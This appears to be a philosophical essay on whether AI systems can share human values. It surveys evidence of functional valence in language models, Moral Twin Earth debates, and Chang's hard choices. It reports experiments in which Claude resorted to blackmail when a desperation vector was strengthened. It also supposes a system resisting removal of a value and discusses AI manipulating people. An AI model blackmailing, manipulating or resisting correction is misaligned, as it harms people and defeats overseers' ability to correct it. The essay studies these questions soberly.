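Language models can act against norms that they can state. *Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026) describes tests in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 resorted to blackmail more often when researchers strengthened its representation of desperation, even though it can readily explain what is wrong with blackmail. Williams asks whether anything moves such a system in the way that pleasure and pain move people. He sets consciousness aside and focuses on functional valence, meaning states that do what pleasant and unpleasant states do, whether or not anyone feels them.

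Williams concentrates on three studies from 2026:

- **Emotions.** Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, found vectors for 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The main dimension along which the vectors differed had a correlation of 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant the emotions are.
- **Wellbeing.** Ren and colleagues showed 56 models pairs of conversations, presented as ones the model had taken part in, and asked which had made it "more happy / less sad". The answers were consistent enough to place the conversations on a single scale.
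- **Success and failure.** Han and colleagues (a different team from the one that looked for Schwartz's circle) trained a small model to find its way through a maze, with rewards for some squares and penalties for others. They found a direction in its representations that distinguished good outcomes from bad ones. The same direction tracked right and wrong answers to mathematics problems.

He then compares these findings with what philosophers and scientists take valence to involve:

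| Criterion | What it requires | Evidence from language models |
|---|---|---|
| Internal state | A temporary state that can be positive or negative, and stronger or weaker | Present in all three studies |
| Triggers | A regular response to events, without anyone asking about it | Present in all three studies |
| Motivation | Seeking more of what is pleasant and less of what is unpleasant, including by changing the feeling itself | Weak, and untested for changing the feeling |
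| Common currency | One scale for comparing very different options | Some evidence |
| "Mineness" | A difference between being in a state and attributing it to someone | Unfavourable so far |
| Effects on thinking | Changes in attention, memory, judgement and sensitivity to losses | Untested |

The first two criteria are easy to meet. When a user mentioned taking a painkiller, for example, Claude's emotion vectors shifted steadily along the valence dimension as the dose rose from safe to dangerous. A system could represent danger to a user this way without being in an unpleasant state itself.

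The best evidence about motivation comes from Ren and colleagues, who gave models a way to end a conversation. Models tended to use it more in the kinds of conversation they rated as making them less happy, though the strength of this tendency varied a good deal between models. Williams points out that a model might have learned that some topics are inappropriate, which could explain both why it rated conversations about them low and why it ended them. Ren and colleagues also did not test whether changing a model's internal state would make it leave. In the Anthropic study, strengthening either the happy or the sad vector made blackmail less likely, so valence alone did not explain that behaviour.

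Williams finds the strongest evidence for a common currency in another study by Gilg and colleagues, who located a direction that tracked how much a model preferred each of several tasks. Strengthening this direction could make the model choose a task it would otherwise have avoided. But removing it barely changed the model's ordinary choices, and the method did not work on a larger model.

The clearest evidence against valence comes from the results on "mineness", which show that Claude uses the same vectors for its own character's fear, a user's fear and a fictional character's fear. We would expect this if the vectors were closer to beliefs about who is afraid. The evidence is not conclusive, because human brains also process their own and other people's emotions in overlapping ways.

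Williams describes other ways to interpret the findings. The states might be desires, which direct a system towards an outcome without being pleasant or unpleasant. They might be beliefs about what is valuable, or about how well a task is going, like those of a chess player who calmly notices that she is losing. Or the model might be playing a character with feelings, as an actor does. Asking which conversation made a model happier could prompt it to play such a character.

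These interpretations have different consequences for whether a model could share a value. If the states are only beliefs about value, the model resembles the amoralist. If they are desires, it could be moved to protect people from humiliation without feeling anything. Williams mentions research showing that wanting and liking depend on different brain networks in mammals, which makes motivation without pleasure more plausible. Evidence against valence in a model is therefore not by itself evidence that the model lacks motivation.

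### What would count against each view

If a system with no stake in its own survival could recognise humiliation that the victim hides, and explain why it matters, as reliably as people do, that would be strong evidence against the claim that understanding a value depends on having such a stake. The test cases would have to be unlike anything in the system's training. Xu and colleagues' valence results are a small step toward such evidence.

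The claim about sharing values needs a harder test. Suppose a system with nothing at stake for itself protected people from ridicule even when nobody was watching, gave up other goals to do so, and resisted attempts to remove this concern. Suppose also that researchers traced all this behavior to a single internal state, which the system used for more than playing a character. That would be strong evidence against the bodily view. An enactivist could still insist that the system values nothing because it cannot die, but the disagreement would then be mainly about the word "value".

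The view that a value is a role any mind could fill is harder to refute. No experiment could reveal a system that filled the whole role but lacked the value, because any sign of the lack would count as a difference in role. But experiments could show that fewer minds can fill the role than functionalists expect. Engineers might build many systems with every part of the role except feeling, and find that they all overlooked the smiling nurse or dropped their concern under pressure. If the failures stopped only when the engineers gave the systems bodily needs of their own, the role would turn out to require something like a body. Adults with prefrontal damage offer a hint of this, since they keep much of their moral knowledge but often stop acting on it. However, their injuries also disrupt planning and self-control, so the loss of feeling may not explain the change in their conduct.

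## Whether two minds that agree on familiar cases share a value

Suppose engineers built a system that protected people from ridicule as reliably as the head nurse does, and the two agreed about every case on the ward for years. They could still disagree about the next case, because any finite set of judgements about humiliation fits many rules, just as Jones's early sums fitted both ordinary addition and Kripke's "quus".

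Suppose the hospital makes a digital copy of a retired consultant so that juniors can practise presenting patients to him. The copy has his manner and many of his memories, and it falters when people laugh at it. The juniors take turns making it stammer. The head nurse tells them to stop because she thinks they are humiliating it, but the system sees nothing wrong. Perhaps she has always followed the rule "don't ridicule anyone who would mind" and the system has followed "don't ridicule living people", and both rules gave the same answer in every earlier case. Ten more new yes-or-no cases could be answered in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways, all consistent with everything the two had agreed about.

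Disagreement about the copy doesn't prove that the two minds hold different values. They may differ about a fact, such as whether the copy feels anything, and agree once they settle it. Or they may both find the case unclear and argue about it, each taking the other's examples seriously. The disagreement is deeper if they know the same facts and neither gives any weight to what the other says.

### Moral Twin Earth

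In 1991 Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons described a similar split between whole communities. They were arguing against a form of moral realism on which "good" refers to an ordinary property, much as "water" refers to H₂O. On Richard Boyd's version, the word refers to whichever property causally regulates people's use of it. Hilary Putnam had earlier imagined a Twin Earth where the rivers contain a liquid that looks like water but isn't H₂O. When its inhabitants say "Water isn't H₂O", they don't contradict us, because their word refers to the other liquid.

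On Horgan and Timmons's Moral Twin Earth, people use "good" and "right" as we do, to decide how to act and whom to blame, but a different property regulates how they use these words. Suppose consequences regulate our use and duties regulate theirs. We say it is right to kill one person to save five, they say it isn't, and we seem to disagree. But if Horgan and Timmons are right about what Boyd's theory implies, both statements are true and don't contradict each other, because "right" refers to different properties on the two planets, as "water" refers to different substances on Earth and Twin Earth.

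Suppose nurses on Earth call ridicule wrong when it hurts the victim, and nurses on Twin Earth call it wrong when it lowers the victim's standing. Ridicule usually does both, so they usually agree. Some colleagues then share a joke about a nurse in a group chat that she will never see. A visitor from Twin Earth says this is wrong, and her host on Earth says it is harmless. If they had to decide together whether to delete the chat, it would be very odd to tell them that they were talking about different things. If they disagreed about whether the joke was "humiliating", however, they might well mean different things by the word. Once the visitor explained that, in her language, people can be humiliated without knowing it, the two could agree to use separate words, but they would still disagree about the chat.

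Dunaway (2016), in *Reference Magnetism as a Solution to the Moral Twin Earth Problem*, says that central normative words seem to keep the same reference through differences in use that would change what many descriptive words refer to, and that realists should be able to explain why. Väyrynen (2018), in *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*, thinks that Boyd's theory was never open to the objection because it also includes a condition about knowledge. On that theory, causes alone do not fix what a word refers to.

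*Moral Twin Earth* (2011), a blog post, argues that the two communities need not agree however long they reflect, because several moral views are internally coherent and the one people end up with may depend on where they started. This challenges realists who hope that enough reflection would produce agreement.

### Whether reality favours some concepts

Some realists reply that words refer more readily to some properties than to others. *Realism and Fundamentality in Ethics and Elsewhere* (Dunaway, 2013) identifies the favored properties, or "reference magnets," as highly fundamental ones, an idea from David Lewis and Theodore Sider. Lewis also used it to argue that "plus" means addition rather than quus, even though our past sums fit both, because addition is the more natural function. If moral properties are fundamental enough, both communities' words could refer to the same one, in which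 case at least one community would be mistaken about it.

Williams (2018), in *Normative Reference Magnets*, instead explains the shared reference through radical interpretation. Roughly, the best interpretation of people makes their conduct reasonable, and refraining from something because one thinks it "wrong" is most reasonable if "wrong" refers to what really is wrong. This fits the view of values as roles, since the word's role helps determine what it refers to. But the explanation also relies on assumptions about which conduct is reasonable, which the two communities might dispute.

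In *Choosing Normative Concepts* (2017), Matti Eklund asks whether there could be normative concepts that guide action as ours do but apply to different things. If there could, it is unclear what would make ours the right ones to use. Reference magnets, properties that words tend to refer to because they are more fundamental than others, don't seem to help. Eklund imagines two communities that use "tasty" for different foods, where one community's word picks out a more fundamental property because its members like food containing a particular chemical element. This would hardly show that they had better taste. Eklund suggests that a concept's role in guiding action might by itself determine what it applies to, in which case no such alternatives to our concepts would exist.

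Clarke-Doane's *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual* (2026) argues that a problem would remain even if realists won all these arguments. Clarke-Doane agrees with Timothy Williamson that moral statements often express truths that don't depend on anyone's mind, and that we know many of them. But suppose that we ought to kill one person to save five, and that we "twin-ought" not to, where "twin-ought" is Moral Twin Earth's counterpart of "ought". A visitor who knew both facts would still have to decide which to act on. Adding that she ought to do what she ought to do wouldn't help, since she also twin-ought to do what she twin-ought to do.

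Clarke-Doane considers several replies. One is that people can know what they ought to do without being motivated to do it. But his question is about how to decide, and even a well-motivated visitor would face it. Another is that the property our "ought" refers to is more natural than its twin. If naturalness is a non-normative fact about properties, it seems irrelevant to what to do, and if it is normative, it will have a twin version too. The most direct reply is that knowing what one ought to do settles what to do. He asks whether "settles" describes another fact. If it does, there is also a fact about what twin-settles the matter, and the same question arises again. If it instead expresses a commitment, the deliberation ends with a commitment rather than with knowledge.

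This is convincing about knowledge, but it doesn't make the two options equally good, because Clarke-Doane grants that the visitor really ought to kill the one. The question may never come up for a head nurse who has always been guided by "ought". It would come up for a mind that had learned both vocabularies but had never lived by either, and that mind could understand our values perfectly without sharing them.

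Clarke-Doane also doubts that people always need to know what they ought to do in order to decide what to do. Someone may decide to rescue a drowning child knowing only that he is drowning and that they can reach him. The head nurse may likewise stay silent at the bedside because of how the junior would feel, without using any moral concept. Two minds might then share her value even if they had no word for "ought" in common.

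### Extending concepts as people would

In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argues that AI systems will often have to apply human concepts in situations that no person has faced. People normally extend a concept by going back and forth between their intuitions about particular cases and a general account of the concept, revising each until they fit together. Carlsmith uses "human-like philosophy" to mean whatever version of this process people would endorse on reflection. He avoids calling it "correct" philosophy because there may be no objectively correct way to extend our moral practices to, say, medical experiments on pigs, and people may still care deeply about extending them in their own way. Teaching this to a machine might be more like raising it in a culture than teaching it mathematics. He adds that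 people might reflect in different ways, so we would also have to ask whose philosophy the machine should learn.

Carlsmith's main example is manipulation. We agree that brainwashing is manipulative, but are much less sure about an emotional speech. A highly capable system might be able to predict how a person would respond to almost anything it could tell them, so it would constantly face new questions about which ways of influencing people are acceptable. It couldn't always ask, because the situation might be too complicated to explain or there might be no time. Asking could itself be manipulative if the system knew that one wording would lead the person to say yes and another to say no. Carlsmith thinks that systematic manipulation of humanity by AI would be a permanent catastrophe.

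He doesn't think machines need to copy human concepts exactly. A system with a slightly odd concept of honesty, which he calls "schmonesty", could be honest in all the cases that matter, particularly if it used the concept to limit its behaviour rather than trying to be as honest as possible. Most of the worst things a system might do, such as killing everyone, are obviously wrong without any philosophy. When a case is hard to classify, less is often at stake. Someone who values life need not worry much about whether a self-copying pattern on a computer is alive. But if the digital consultant can suffer, being an unusual case does not make his suffering matter less.

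Carlsmith separates being able to do human-like philosophy from being disposed to do it. He expects sufficiently advanced systems to have the ability by default, since they would know how people extend their concepts, though perhaps not early enough to help with safety research. He worries more about the disposition. Developers can check a forecast against later events, but no later event will show whether the head nurse or the system was right about the copy. If human ways of reflecting are also peculiar to humans, a system is less likely to adopt them as a side effect of learning to reason well about other things. He thinks researchers can make real progress now, and proposes training systems on good examples of people extending a concept to a real new case and studying how systems change their views when they have the chance to reflect.

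### Values that people make by choosing

Carlsmith's aim assumes there is a way people would go on. The philosopher Ruth Chang thinks that in some choices people have to create part of the answer. *Hard Choices* (Chang, 2017) argues that these choices are hard because the options are "on a par", meaning that we can compare them, but neither is better and they are not equally good.

Suppose the head nurse has to choose between open meetings, where staff learn from each other's mistakes but sometimes feel embarrassed, and private notes, which embarrass nobody but teach less. She thinks neither is better. If they were equally good, any small improvement to one, such as a better speaker at the meetings, would make it the better option. But she still thinks neither is better after such an improvement, so they aren't equal. Philosophers call this the small improvement test. The test can't rule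 out that one option is better and she doesn't know which, because a small improvement wouldn't resolve that uncertainty either.

Chang thinks people respond to such choices by committing or drifting. *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, gives her example of someone choosing a partner from Tom, Dick and Harry, who are on a par. If she commits to Harry, she makes him the best person for her to spend her life with, but if she drifts into living with him, he remains on a par with the others. How people respond to hard choices helps determine what they value from then on. If the head nurse commits to openness, she may later have reason to accept some embarrassment she would once have prevented.

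If this is right, a complete record of her values before the choice would not show which option is better. Even a perfect forecast of her commitment wouldn't replace it, because the commitment itself makes one option better. Some philosophers would reply that she discovers what she already cared about more. Wentworth and Lorell's account, on which people learn about their own values from evidence, fits that description at least as well.

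Chang proposes building systems that recognise hard choices and hand them to people. *The Parity Model*, a page from Oxford's Faculty of Law, describes a one-year project to develop simplified versions. A recruitment program would flag two candidates who were on a par, and the hiring committee would discuss what mattered most and commit to it. Their decision would change how the program judged later candidates. In *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview in Cherwell, Chang calls this fix expensive but necessary for alignment, because a system that forces a ranking on such options distorts people's values.

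The main objection is that people often can't step in. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, points out that a self-driving car may face many hard choices on one journey, and handing each one to the driver would be dangerous and defeat the purpose of the car. This is much less of a problem for a hiring committee, which can take a week to decide. Wang also notes that we have long let ordinary computer programs choose for us without expecting them to recognise hard choices, so Chang needs to explain why AI systems should have to recognise them.

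Options that are on a par are also technically difficult to represent. Many systems combine all their objectives into one score, which, like Lewis's *U*, leaves no room for parity. Others list every option that no alternative beats on all counts, but such a list can include both preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake, which are not on a par. Records of people's choices don't help much, since someone who picked private notes may have preferred them, picked at random, or come to prefer them by deliberating.

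Wang suggests using several scoring rules at once, each with a slightly different but acceptable set of weights, and treating a choice as hard when the rules disagree. For example, let the meetings score 8 for learning and 4 for dignity, and private notes 5 and 7. A better speaker raises the meetings' score for learning to 8.5. The totals depend on how much dignity counts:

| Option | Dignity counts for 40% | Dignity counts for 50% | Dignity counts for 60% |
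|---|---|---|---|
| Open meetings | 6.4 | 6.0 | 5.6 |
| Private notes | 5.8 | 6.0 | 6.2 |
| Open meetings with a better speaker | 6.7 | 6.25 | 5.8 |

A system that used only the middle column would rate the options as equal, then choose the meetings as soon as the speaker improved. If it used all three columns, its rules would give conflicting results both before and after the improvement, so it would classify the choice as hard. Wang offers this as a concept and hasn't tested it. Someone would also have to decide which weights are acceptable, which is a judgement about values.

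A system that recognises a hard choice may still be unable to resolve it. To commit as Chang thinks people do, it would have to revise its own objectives, which Wang says no existing system can do in the way people can. Wang also warns that a system with this ability might revise its objectives in ways people would regret.

### What would count as the same value

A functionalist compares the roles that values play in each mind, including what each mind would do in cases that haven't come up. The disagreement about the consultant's copy is therefore evidence that the head nurse and the system never held exactly the same value. Lewis would first check whether a difference in belief explains the disagreement, as he did with Karl. If none does, we may count one value or two similar ones, depending on how finely we describe the role.

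On the bodily view, agreement about cases matters much less than what each mind has at stake. The head nurse and a colleague who laughs at the copy both have a standing they could lose and know how losing it feels, so they could share a value even if they disagree about how far it extends. The system has nothing comparable to lose, so it would not share the value even if it had told the juniors to stop.

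If people learn values by taking part in practices, two minds share a value when each can correct the other and must answer the other's challenges. As McDowell said of rules, past verdicts don't settle the next one. Staff who argued all week about teasing the copy would still share a value. If they stopped arguing and half the ward kept teasing it, they might end up with two values under one name.

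Someone who defines values inside a model of the world would ask which hidden quantity each mind is tracking. If the head nurse tracks suffering and the system tracks a living person's reputation, they have always had different values, and the copy is the first case to separate the two quantities. If both track suffering but disagree about how much the copy suffers, they share a value and need better evidence. The copy might also cause an ontological crisis, if neither mind's model had a place for a person who runs on a computer.

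For a rationalist such as Korsgaard, the two minds share a value if they recognise the same requirement, for example to respect any being that can reflect on its reasons. They would then have to find out whether the copy is such a being, and one of them may be wrong. People who trace values to human history can't assume that either mind is wrong. On their view, the system shares our value only if it would apply that value to new cases roughly as we would, and people may not all apply it to the copy in the same way.
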